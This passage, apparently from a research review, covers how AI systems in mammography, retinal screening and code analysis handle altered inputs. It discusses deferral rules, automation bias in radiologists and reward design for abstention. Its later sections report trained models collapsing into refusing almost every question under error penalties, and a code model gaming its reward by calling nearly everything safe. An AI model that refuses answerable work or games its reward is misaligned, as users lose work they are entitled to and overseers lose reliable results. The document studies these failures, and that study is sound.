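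The theorem considers local interventions, which change one variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the others, such as setting it to a particular value or adding a constant. It also allows random mixtures of them. The agent's regret under an intervention $\sigma$ is the utility it loses compared with the best possible policy for that situation:

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U].$$

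Here $\pi_\sigma$ is the agent's policy under $\sigma$, and $\pi^*_\sigma$ is the best one.

Richens and Everitt show that if an agent has no regret under any mixture of local interventions, its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct the arrows and probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction may miss some weak causal links, and its error grows in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model can find good policies for all these interventions.

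The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its mind. Write $\Delta(\sigma)$ for the advantage of flagging a case over not flagging it under intervention $\sigma$. If intervention $\sigma_1$ happens with probability $p$ and $\sigma_2$ otherwise, the best decision switches where

$$p\,\Delta(\sigma_1) + (1-p)\,\Delta(\sigma_2) = 0.$$

If a perfect agent starts flagging cases at $p = 0.25$, flagging must gain three times as much under $\sigma_1$ as it loses under $\sigma_2$. Enough such switching points determine the whole network.

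The main version of the theorem assumes that the agent is told which intervention has occurred. Richens and Everitt choose this case because it is easier for the agent, and an agent that isn't told needs at least the same knowledge. The theorem also covers agents that do well without being told, because they could ignore the information if they had it.

The agent still needs to know which intervention occurred when two interventions produce identical inputs that call for different decisions. A causal model can represent how a lumpectomy changes breast tissue, but the system also needs to find out whether a particular patient has had one.

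Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. To judge the patients' risks without retraining, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the disease and how the disease produces its symptoms. A medical AI system would need similar knowledge.

The theorem proves less about practical systems than the paper's title may suggest. It requires robustness to interventions on every variable in the environment, whereas a mammography tool has to handle only a limited number of changes, such as scars, clips and implants. Partial causal knowledge may be enough for that. The proof also excludes tasks in which the decision itself changes the outcome, although according to the paper it can probably be extended to them. It therefore covers estimating a pneumonia patient's risk under a given treatment, but not choosing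 the treatment.

### When history misleads

A wrong history can do more harm than none, because it gives the system a reason to dismiss a real finding. DYNAMICDX includes a stress test with corrupted answers to the models' history questions, but the benchmark is poorly suited to estimating this harm because even correct answers made little difference. When Li and colleagues replaced the history that a model had obtained after watching the video with the one it had obtained without it, accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points. Replacing the test results in the same way lowered it by 12.1 points. The charts contained answers to few of the models' questions about the patient's past. A false entry for a lumpectomy could matter much more to a tool that uses it to explain a distortion.

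Models can also rely too much on an earlier conclusion. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) asked models to estimate the risk that an intensive-care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. The models assessed each patient several times, with and without seeing their own previous estimate. For the main model, Qwen3-8B, the previous estimate made the new one less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. The average error also rose for all seven other models.

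An earlier estimate can reasonably have some influence on a new one, since the earlier one may reflect information that is no longer available. Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's current data fixed and changed only the number they presented as the previous estimate. Raising it from 10% to 90% increased the new estimate by an average of 26.2 percentage points.

Instructions didn't solve the problem. Telling the model to assess the current evidence first slightly reduced the influence of the previous estimate but didn't make the new one more accurate. Warning the model that the previous estimate might be wrong increased the average error. A stricter rule worked better. It used the previous estimate only if the patient's breathing measurements had clearly moved in the same direction as the change that estimate caused in the model's prediction. Among the predictions that this rule changed, the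 share that got worse fell from 60.4% to 46.9%. But the rule used the previous estimate in only 5.6% of cases, and on average the results were no more accurate than if the model had never seen it.

These were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and Qwen3-8B was barely better than chance at the task (AUROC 0.545). A model that can interpret the measurements properly may depend less on its earlier answer. Still, the results are a reason to pass on facts that remain true, such as "lumpectomy, left breast, 2023", and leave out old conclusions such as "low risk", which may no longer be true when the next image arrives.

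Finally, a model can use history as a shortcut, as models did with chest drains when detecting collapsed lungs. With the earlier report and no scans, the brain-scan model scored 0.158, two thirds of its full score, because it had learned which changes usually follow a given report. This is a useful starting point, but it fails when a patient's disease takes an unexpected course. Similarly, a mammography tool given the words "previous lumpectomy" could learn to lower its score for the whole breast. It would raise fewer false alarms at scars but might miss a new tumour a few centimetres away.

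Developers can test whether a model really compares a patient's earlier and current scans by changing the images and leaving the rest of the history alone. *Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI* reports a test in which researchers swapped the two scans. The model's judgement of whether findings had improved or worsened fell below chance, as it should if the model compares them.

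## When to hand a case to a person

The simplest rule is to exclude altered inputs in advance. LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR) screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. It is autonomous, meaning a clinic can act on its result without an eye doctor reviewing the photographs. Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* excludes patients who have had laser treatment of the retina, injections into either eye, or retinal surgery.

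The exclusion restricts the system to patients like those in its main trial. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy. The system detected 87.2% of the patients with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. Laser treatment leaves scars on the retina, and a trial of people without known retinopathy can't show how the system would interpret those scars. With the exclusion, the clinic doesn't need a trace detector or an estimate of how often the system errs on treated eyes.

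Staff need to know the patient's history. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) summary, the software receives two photographs of each eye and returns one of three results: more than mild retinopathy, no more than mild retinopathy, or insufficient image quality. None of these indicates a treated eye, so staff have to ask the patient or check the chart. The system is meant only for people who have never been diagnosed with retinopathy, so staff also have to check for an earlier diagnosis. That check can catch treated eyes, because laser treatment in people with diabetes usually follows such a diagnosis. But a patient who forgets the treatment may forget the diagnosis too, and one clinic's records often lack what another clinic did.

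The exclusion also leaves some people without a test. When the FDA authorised the system, FDA official Malvina Eydelman said that about half of people with diabetes don't see their eye doctor every year (University of Iowa Research Park, 2018). Treated patients in that half get no help from the system, although earlier treatment often means that their disease was already serious. Digital Diagnostics instructs clinics to retest or refer patients when the system gives no result, but its indications contain no such instruction for patients excluded in advance. Excluding these patients therefore counts as deferral only if the clinic refers them to someone else.

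### Exclusions in other device documents

DermaSensor shines light on a suspicious skin lesion and advises doctors who are not dermatologists whether to monitor it or investigate further. According to the FDA summary, in a copy published by Innolitics, the device has not been tested on previously biopsied lesions, scars or tattoos. It might work well on a scar, but a doctor has no test data to show whether it does.

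In May 2025, the FDA authorised Allix5, software that predicts a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer. As a condition of sale, the FDA requires labels for this kind of software to state its limitations or describe the groups for whom it may perform worse or has not been validated (FDA, 2025). Allix5 also needs a mammogram of both breasts, so its design already excludes women who have lost a breast.

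Transpara has no comparable exclusion for operated breasts. FDA (2024), which clears a newer version (2.1.0) than the one Johns Hopkins used, describes the intended patients only as women undergoing screening. The manufacturer checked subgroups such as age, ethnicity, breast density and type of lesion, but not earlier surgery. The safeguard is a general warning not to base decisions solely on Transpara. The new version can compare a mammogram with earlier ones and adjust its findings, which might reduce false alarms at old scars.

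Another manufacturer included altered inputs in its tests. Innolitics' *Saige-Dx (3.1.0)* reports that the test data for Saige-Dx, a tool that looks for signs of cancer on mammograms, included women with implants and women with one breast. Including these groups serves more women than excluding them, if the manufacturer reports their results separately.

### Chow's rule

An exclusion treats every altered input alike, even when the alteration doesn't affect the decision. Chow's rule (1970) instead applies to each case separately and defers to a person when the expected loss from the best available decision exceeds the loss from deferring.

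*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes the simplest version, in which the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and $c$ for deferring. If $p$ is the probability of disease, the system answers "disease" when $p$ is above $1-c$, answers "healthy" when $p$ is below $c$, and defers in between. With $c = 0.2$, it defers every case where the probability of disease is between 20% and 80%.

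Missing a cancer is worse than recalling a healthy woman for more tests, so screening needs a separate cost for each error. Write $M$ for the cost of a missed cancer, $F$ for the cost of a false recall and $D$ for the cost of deferring. Recalling a woman has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$, and not recalling her has an expected cost of $pM$. The system should defer when

$$\min\bigl(pM,\ (1-p)F\bigr) > D.$$

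$D$ includes the reader's time, any delay and the expected harm from the reader's mistakes, so it can differ from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as a function of the input, $c(x)$. Developers can estimate these quantities separately or train a model to decide directly whether to hand over the case.

Suppose that a tool decides on recalls by itself and that a missed cancer is ten times as harmful as a false recall. If deferral is not an option, recall does less expected harm when the probability of cancer, $p$, satisfies $10p > 1-p$, which means $p$ is above 1/11, or about 9.1%. The table applies this threshold to women with an elevated Transpara score, using the estimates from Johns Hopkins and the ends of their 95% confidence intervals. Harm is measured in units of one false recall.

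| Group | Probability of cancer | Expected cost of recall | Expected cost of no recall | Cheaper decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure, low end | 11.1% | 0.89 | 1.11 | Recall |
| No procedure, estimate | 13.6% | 0.86 | 1.36 | Recall |
| No procedure, high end | 16.6% | 0.83 | 1.66 | Recall |
| Prior surgery, low end | 2.9% | 0.97 | 0.29 | No recall |
| Prior surgery, estimate | 5.5% | 0.95 | 0.55 | No recall |
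| Prior surgery, high end | 10.0% | 0.90 | 1.00 | Recall |

For women without a procedure, recall is the better decision across the whole interval. After surgery, the better decision changes within the interval, so we can't tell from the data which one to make. An altered input can therefore call for deferral because its probability is poorly known. A single confidence score doesn't show this uncertainty. Both groups get the same label, "elevated", although one estimate is based on 81 cancers and the other on nine. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are known exactly, which never happens in practice.

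How much the imprecision matters depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false recall. A hospital that went by the best estimate of 5.5% would not recall the women who had had surgery. If the true figure were 10%, this would do more harm than recalling them, but only by the equivalent of 0.1 false recalls per woman. If a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a false recall, however, the threshold for recall falls to 4.8%, just below the best estimate. Not recalling would then be worse by 1.1 false recalls per woman if the true figure were 10%, and recalling would be worse by 0.4 if it were 2.9%. The case for deferral is stronger here because either decision could be a serious mistake.

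A person's review is worthwhile only if the person can tell apart cases that the tool can't. At Johns Hopkins, 165 women had an elevated score after surgery, and nine of them (5.5%) had cancer. If, hypothetically, the tool had marked a scar that had not changed for years in 100 of these women, and one of those 100 had cancer, the other 65 would include eight cancers, or 12.3%.

A radiologist with the earlier images could recall only those 65, resulting in 57 false recalls and one missed cancer, for a total loss of 67, or 0.41 per woman. Without a review, the single decision for the group with the lowest loss is to recall nobody, which misses nine cancers and gives a loss of 0.55 per woman. Review would therefore be worthwhile if each reading added a loss of less than about 0.14 of a false recall. A radiologist without the earlier images might not be able to sort the women at all, in which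 case review would only add to the loss.

### Options short of deferral

Asking for the history is worthwhile when the answer could change the decision. The answer could matter after an elevated score, because at a cost ratio of ten to one the best estimates with and without surgery fall on opposite sides of the threshold. After an intermediate score, it wouldn't change the decision, because only about 1% of women have cancer whether or not they have had surgery. Asking takes a few seconds, but a patient may not remember which eye or breast was operated on.

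An agent that may hold stale information can read the source again, which takes one lookup and no staff time. But in the clinic-booking test, Opus 5 rarely did so even when reminded, so it is safer for the software to fetch the current value just before the agent books or pays. Rereading doesn't help with a scar, because the mammogram will look the same the second time.

A model can also answer conditionally. If a user asks whether a German tenant can object to an eviction notice by email, the model could answer yes for objections since January 2025 and no for earlier ones. This works if the user knows which condition applies. It works less well when the model is unsure about several past events, since three yes-or-no questions allow eight different histories. An agent that has to approve an insurance claim can't use a conditional answer, because it must enter one amount.

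Adding a warning to an ordinary answer is the easiest option and probably the weakest. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review, describes an experiment in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even when they knew the system was unreliable. A general warning leaves the reader to work out which results to doubt. A specific warning, such as "the marked area overlaps a lumpectomy scar from 2023", may work better because it gives the reader something to check, but the experiment used a general warning, so it isn't evidence for this.

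### How wrong AI results affect the reader

A person who takes over a case may repeat the model's mistake. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists which of 90 chest X-rays needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the images came from patients with lung cancer. The radiologists read the same images four times, at least a month apart, the first time without AI. In the other three sessions, each image was labeled "Normal" or "Abnormal". The radiologists believed an AI program had produced the labels, but a researcher had chosen them and made 12 wrong.

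The table shows how often the radiologists made the wrong decision on those 12 images. A false positive is an unnecessary CT scan, and a false negative is a cancer without a follow-up.

| Session | False positives (8 images) | False negatives (4 images) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI result saved in the patient's record | 86.0% | 33.0% |
| AI result not saved | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| AI result saved, with a box around the suspicious area | 80.5% | 20.7% |

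This was a pilot study, and its estimates are rough. Bernstein and colleagues analysed results from only five radiologists, after excluding a sixth who had doubted the cover story. The confidence interval for the 51.4% runs from 19.4% to 82.3%. A figure that high without any AI suggests the eight healthy images were hard. The session with boxes always came last, so practice may explain part of its better result. The radiologists also had no patient histories, the main thing a person should have when reviewing an altered input.

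*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a larger experiment that found a stronger effect. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% of mammograms correctly, down from 79.7%, and very experienced ones rated 45.5% correctly, down from 82.3%. A tool that does well on ordinary breasts but makes mistakes on scarred ones could mislead its users in the same way, because they would learn to trust it on the unaltered majority.

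Experience gave more protection in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. For very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63.3%. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, too few to show that experts are immune, and the mammography results suggest they aren't.

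But readers don't always trust software more than a colleague. In some screening programmes, two people read every mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested what happens when the first opinion comes from AI. When the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of deciding correctly if it came from AI rather than from a person. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8%) than with a person (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

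### Whether to show the model's guess

If a wrong suggestion misleads the person reviewing a case, the system could defer without showing its prediction. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) supports this. In its wildlife conservation data, people judged cases more accurately when they knew the AI had deferred but didn't see its prediction.

The evidence from medicine is less favourable. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), withholding some of the AI's predictions undid part of the harm that inaccurate ones caused to treatment decisions. But clinicians who knew the AI had withheld a prediction made significantly more false negative errors. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign there was nothing to find. A message giving the reason, such as "no score because of surgery on the left breast", might prevent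 that misunderstanding.

Withholding everything would also discard findings that people need. In the Seoul study, the tool caught some of the cancers that the radiologists missed. One compromise is to show the tool's output only after the radiologist has recorded a judgement. The FDA order for Allix5 already specifies that the radiologist should consider the risk score after interpreting the mammogram. For a lumpectomy scar, the radiologist would decide what the distortion means before seeing the tool's circle around it.

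The person needs the history along with the case. A radiologist can open last year's images, ask the woman about her operation or order an ultrasound, none of which an image-only tool can do. But a radiologist with a long queue may not search for an operation that nobody has mentioned. The handover should include the reason for the deferral, the location of the trace and the earlier version of the input. For a patched function, that means the old code and the commit, and for an insurance claim, the old and new limits and the time of the change.

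### How much work deferral creates

The number of cases a person has to review depends heavily on the rule for selecting them. Suppose again that a tool decides on recalls by itself, and that Johns Hopkins sends a radiologist some of the mammograms of women with earlier surgery or a clip. The table shows the results of three rules, calculated from the hospital's published rates.

| Mammograms sent to a radiologist | Total in seven months | Per day | Cancers among them |
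|---|---|---|---|
| All altered | 5,140 | 24 | 41 |
| Altered, with an intermediate or elevated score | about 2,480 | 12 | 37 |
| Altered, with an elevated score | 327 | 1.5 | 17 |

The narrowest rule covers one cancer for every 19 readings, but it would leave 24 of the 41 cancers to a tool that had not given them an elevated score. A person who reviews only the alarms can correct false positives but can't find the cancers that the tool failed to flag. The widest rule covers every cancer, at 125 readings per cancer, and most of those readings would be over-deferrals.

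Trials of AI in double reading suggest that automation can also move work from one stage to another. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* cites a trial in which replacing the second radiologist with AI halved independent human readings and kept cancer detection about the same, but left 38% more disagreements for someone to settle. In an evaluation by Marinovich and colleagues, total human readings fell by 41% while such disagreements rose by 11%. False alarms at scars and clips would probably add to these disagreements, and the person who settles them needs the earlier images most.

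## Training a model to defer

Exclusions and cost thresholds leave the model unchanged, but developers can also train a model to decide when to hand over a case. None of the studies below trains a model to defer specifically on altered inputs. Some teach models to defer or abstain (decline to answer) on hard questions, and others train models on inputs from before and after a change. Hui and colleagues come closest to combining the two with STT-Agent-4B, an agent trained to adapt when its surroundings change and to tell the user when a change has made the task impossible.

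### What the training data must contain

A model has to learn which changes to an input are reasons to defer. If every mammogram with a scar in the training data were labeled "defer", the model would learn to defer whenever it detected a scar, much as classifiers learned to report a collapsed lung whenever they detected a chest drain. Training on matched versions of the same input can prevent this if some of the changes matter and others don't. For the `save_name` function from the section on code, a set of matched versions could look like this.

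| Version of the function | Right output |
|---|---|
| Original, with no length check | Vulnerable |
| Original with its variables renamed | Vulnerable |
| Check against the buffer's real size added | Safe |
| Check with too high a limit added (`len > 64`) | Vulnerable |
| Check added through a helper function that the model can't read | Defer |

In this table, an added check appears with three different correct outputs, so the model can't get them all right just by detecting whether a check was added. It should defer only in the last row, where the answer depends on code it doesn't have.

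Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) used data with a similar structure in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. Part of it comes from QuestBench, which removes one necessary value from each of its school maths problems so that they can't be solved. About 60% of their training examples were unanswerable and 40% answerable.

Mammograms are harder to match. Even if a hospital has images of the same breast from before and after an operation, the earlier ones may show the disease that led to the surgery, so the scar may not be the only difference.

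### Adding a "defer" output

A classifier normally gives a probability to each possible answer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, add one more output, "defer", and make all the probabilities sum to 1. For each training case they need the right answer $y$ and the decision an expert made. Training then minimises this loss:

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) \;-\; \mathbb{1}[\text{expert right}]\,\log p(\text{defer} \mid x).$$

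The first term is the usual loss for a classifier, and it shrinks as the model gives more probability to the right answer. The second term applies only when the expert is right, and it shrinks as the model gives more probability to deferring.

Suppose a mammogram shows no cancer, and the model gives 50% to "no cancer", 20% to "cancer" and 30% to "defer". The first term is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If the radiologist was right, the second term adds −log 0.3, or 1.20, and training moves probability from "cancer" to "defer". If the radiologist was wrong, the second term is zero, and training moves probability from the other two outputs to "no cancer".

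Over many cases, these adjustments reach a balance. Suppose that, among mammograms that look alike to the model, 70% show no cancer and 30% show cancer. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the loss is lowest when the model divides each of these shares, and the expert's accuracy, by 1 plus that accuracy. The table gives the result for two radiologists.

| Output | Radiologist right in 90% of cases | Radiologist right in 60% of cases |
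|---|---|---|
| No cancer | 36.8% | 43.8% |
| Cancer | 15.8% | 18.8% |
| Defer | 47.4% | 37.5% |
| Decision | Defer | No cancer |

The model defers when the expert is more likely to be right than the model's own best answer. By contrast, Chow's rule with a fixed penalty for deferring does not depend on who receives the case.

Training a model to defer suits altered inputs because the expert can have information that the model lacks. A radiologist may do better than the model on scarred breasts because she has last year's images. The model can learn to defer to her without receiving those images, as long as its input contains a trace that distinguishes such cases from others.

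The radiologists whose decisions go into the training data should have the same access to patient history as the radiologists who will receive the deferred cases. If they have less, the model will underestimate how much radiologists can help and will defer too rarely.

The table also shows how a model can learn the habits of one expert. Both columns describe the same images, but a model trained on the first radiologist's decisions would keep sending these cases to the second radiologist, even though the second is right less often than the model. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) lists later versions of the method that choose among several experts or learn to defer to a population of them.

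In its basic form, the loss treats a missed cancer and a false recall as equally bad. Mozannar and Sontag also give a general form that weights each output by how far its penalty falls below the highest penalty. If the penalty is 10 for a missed cancer, 1 for a false recall and 0.2 for a deferral, the weights for a woman with cancer are 10 for recall, 9.8 for deferral and 0 for no recall. For a woman without cancer, they are 0 for recall, 0.8 for deferral and 1 for no recall. Medical testing of the method is limited, because the experts in Mozannar and Sontag's chest X-ray experiment were simulated.

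### Adding deferral to a finished model

A hospital that buys a commercial tool usually can't retrain it, but it can train a separate rule for when to use the tool's answer. CoDoC, a system for medical images, does this by learning from a finished model's scores when to defer to the clinician.

A rule that uses only the score can't distinguish a woman who scores 80 because of a scar from one who scores 80 because of a tumour. A rule for altered inputs should therefore also use the surgical history.

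Mozannar and Sontag identify another weakness of adding deferral after training. In their example, a simple classifier has to handle two groups of patients that need different rules, and the expert is always right about the larger group. A classifier trained without the option to defer compromises between the groups and does badly on both. If it learns to defer while it learns to classify, it can leave the larger group to the expert and specialise in the other. The advantage matters most when the model is small or the data are scarce. A large network may be able to learn both groups.

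### Rewards for language models

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess can only help. A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, deferring earns 0 and an error costs $k$. A model that is right with probability $p$ earns on average

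$$p - k(1-p)$$

by answering. This is more than 0 only if

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

For $k = 3$, answering raises the model's expected score only when its confidence is above 75%. At 60% confidence, it would lose 0.6 points on average, and at 90% it would gain 0.6. *TruthRL* (2025) uses $k = 1$, which sets the threshold at 50%.

Deferral also takes up someone's time. If each deferral carries a penalty of $d$, the threshold falls to $(k-d)/(1+k)$, or 65% for $k = 3$ and $d = 0.4$. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting the reward for abstaining directly controls the balance between accuracy and false answers.

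Merely telling a model about the penalty has little effect. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions from maths, medicine and science, and told them that an error would lose them up to 100 points. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong.

Training with the penalty worked much better. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on difficult competition maths problems.

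| Penalty $k$ in training | Confidence needed | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | 91% | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

With a penalty of 1, the model made about five fewer errors per 100 problems and lost one correct answer. Raising the penalty to 10 prevented another three or four errors, but the model lost about 25 more correct answers. The higher penalty is worthwhile only if an error does at least seven times as much harm as a needless deferral.

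One model can't easily serve users with different tolerances for error. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model with varying penalties and stated the current penalty in the prompt, its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across models trained separately for each penalty.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives the full reward to any response that is correct or expresses uncertainty, so a model could earn it every time by always expressing uncertainty. In practice, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one factual test and 27.5% in a science test. According to the paper, this is because keeping the correct answers changes the model's behaviour least. The result therefore depends on the starting model as well as the reward.

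### Reasoning training can weaken abstention

Training a model to reason at length usually makes its answers more accurate, but it can also make the model less likely to abstain. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including some with missing context, false premises or answers that had changed since training. Two models with added reasoning training abstained correctly 24% less often on average than the versions without it. They often invented the missing information and gave a definite answer, even when their written reasoning expressed doubt.

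The models in that test, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old, but Tsvilodub and colleagues found the same pattern in September 2026 with newer open models from six families. The reasoning models were less reliable at abstaining than at answering, even though the prompt warned them that information might be missing, while the reverse was true of their counterparts without reasoning training.

The reasoning models often identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning text, then carried on. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that such models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

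Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore added a reward that penalises reasoning after the model has determined whether anything is missing. In models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, this improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%, without reducing the models' ability to answer. A similar reward might help a model that detects a contradiction in an edited chart and then explains it away. But it wouldn't help if the edit left the chart complete and consistent, because there would be nothing for the model to detect.

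### How a penalty can cause over-deferral

A penalty for errors can also teach a model to defer on questions it could answer. Suppose half of the training cases are altered inputs that the model gets right 50% of the time, and half are ordinary inputs that it gets right 90% of the time. With $k = 3$, the model earns −1 on average for answering an altered case and 0.6 for answering an ordinary one. The best policy is to defer the altered cases and answer the others, which earns 0.3 on average. But answering everything earns −0.2, so a model that hasn't yet learned to separate the groups does better by deferring everything, which earns 0.

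*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model can get stuck declining to answer almost every question. The model uses part of the same mechanism to decide whether to answer easy and hard questions, so losses on hard questions also make it less likely to answer easy ones. Once it almost never answers, it rarely earns the reward that would correct this. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but the penalty's corrective effect fades at the same rate as the reward's.

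The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions and tested it on 500 new easy ones. In all three runs, the median probability that the model would answer an easy question fell from 100% to less than 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control experiment, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 100%.

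The average reward rises during such a collapse, because always deferring earns more than always answering. A developer who watches only the average reward would think the training was going well. *KARL* (2026) calls this danger an "abstention trap", which a model enters early in training, before it has explored enough correct answers.

Some models avoid collapse or recover from it. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model regained the ability to answer after more than 6,000 steps. In Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments on logic puzzles, a model trained with $k = 10$ refused 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 but only 10% by step 300. With $k = 20$, their model ended up refusing everything.

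A common training method can also change the penalty without the developer noticing. GRPO generates several responses to the same question and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward lies from the group's average. If one response in a group of $G$ answers and the rest defer, its score is

$$\frac{r - r/G}{|r|\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \pm\sqrt{G-1},$$

where $r$ is its reward. The size of $r$ cancels out, so an error counts the same whether the penalty is 1 or 10. Che and colleagues show that the threshold then moves to 50%, whatever the developer intended. A model that rarely answers would learn to answer at 60% confidence even with $k = 3$.

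They propose that the model answer every question during training and also report its confidence $c$. Software then applies the threshold when people use the model. The reward is

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2,$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term rewards honest confidence, but on its own it would also reward failure. A model that is right 40% of the time and reports 40% earns 0.76 on average, while one that is always wrong and reports 0% earns 1. Setting $\alpha$ above 1 removes this incentive. With $\alpha = 2$, the first model earns 1.56 and the second still earns 1.

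With this reward, the share of questions on which the small model's confidence passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state and did not test confidence stated in words. Mohamadi and colleagues found that their penalty method did better than a model trained to state its confidence whenever errors were penalized. The model could solve most of their maths problems, whereas Che and colleagues built a mixture in which answering everything loses points. Training data with many difficult altered inputs could resemble that mixture.

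### Training on vulnerable and patched code

Matched pairs are plentiful in code, and two recent studies trained models on them. Neither study let its model defer, but they show how much a model can learn from seeing both versions.

Lu, Rostami Mazrae and Lagaisse (2026), in *PatchCon*, trained a small model on Linux kernel functions. The model turns each function into a list of numbers. Training moves the lists for vulnerable functions closer together and pushes them away from the lists for safe functions. The push is twice as strong when the safe function is the patched version of the vulnerable one.

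PatchCon got 32.6% of 432 test pairs right, compared with 20.6% for DELTA, the best of the other methods the team trained on the same data. Without patched pairs in training, PatchCon's score was only 7.2%. But the score also dropped, to 17.4%, when training pushed the patched pairs apart four times as hard. It was 14.4% when the team removed the pairs of unrelated vulnerable and safe functions, so a model apparently needs those pairs as well as the patched ones.

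In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a language model that explains its verdicts, and gave it related code from outside each function.

| Training | Pairs right |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5% |
| Supervised, on correct explanations from a larger model | 15.0% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 21.1% |

The final score almost equals that of the larger model that supplied the explanations (21.6%). But in 69% of the pairs, the trained model still found no sign of the target flaw in either version. Putting both versions of a function in the same training batch raised the score only from 18.8% to 18.9% with the full data, and from 16.0% to 17.1% with a smaller, filtered set.

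The choice of reward mattered more. When Li and colleagues rewarded the model for naming the right type of weakness, it learned to call almost everything safe, which was easier. When they rewarded only the right verdict, they also reinforced lucky guesses, and the model became worse than it had been before reinforcement learning. Rewards worked when a second model checked whether the explanation matched the real cause. Deferral may need a similar check, because a model could otherwise be rewarded for deferring on a patched function even if it had misread the patch.

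The study also shows a risk in using an input's history to write training examples. In one version, the larger model saw the commit message and the patch before it wrote its explanations. The smaller model, which received only the code, learned to cite vulnerability reports and flaws that didn't exist. It got about a third as many pairs right as a model trained on explanations written without that information. If training explanations refer to an input's history, the model should also receive that history when it is used.

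### An agent trained in changing environments

Hui and colleagues built STT-Agent-4B from a 4-billion-parameter model. They first trained it on 2,212 recorded attempts at tasks disrupted by a sudden change. A language model had edited these recordings to correct the three failure patterns described earlier. It removed blind retries, made the agent read the current state again after a change, and added a final check of the result. They then trained the agent on further tasks with reinforcement learning.

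| Version | Impossible tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.0% | 10.6% |
| Trained on unedited recordings | 47.0% | 23.1% |
| Trained on edited recordings | 61.1% | 25.1% |
| With reinforcement learning added | 64.4% | 27.2% |

STT-Agent-4B beats some much larger open models, but its overall score of 27.17% is well below the 35.39% of Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the test. The abstract nevertheless says that STT-Agent-4B outperforms frontier models.

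The claim does hold for the impossible tasks, where STT-Agent-4B scored highest of all the models, just ahead of DeepSeek V3.2 (63.3%) and well ahead of Opus 4.6 (52.2%). With only 30 such tasks, the lead over DeepSeek means little, but the rise from 10% is large. This is the most direct evidence that a model can learn to stop and report after a change.

The agent's success rate on the solvable tasks also nearly doubled, from about 11% to 21%, so it wasn't just giving up on everything. It still failed almost four in five of these tasks. The scores don't separate tasks it wrongly declared impossible from those it attempted and got wrong, so over-deferral could account for some of the failures.

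### Interventions missing from the training data

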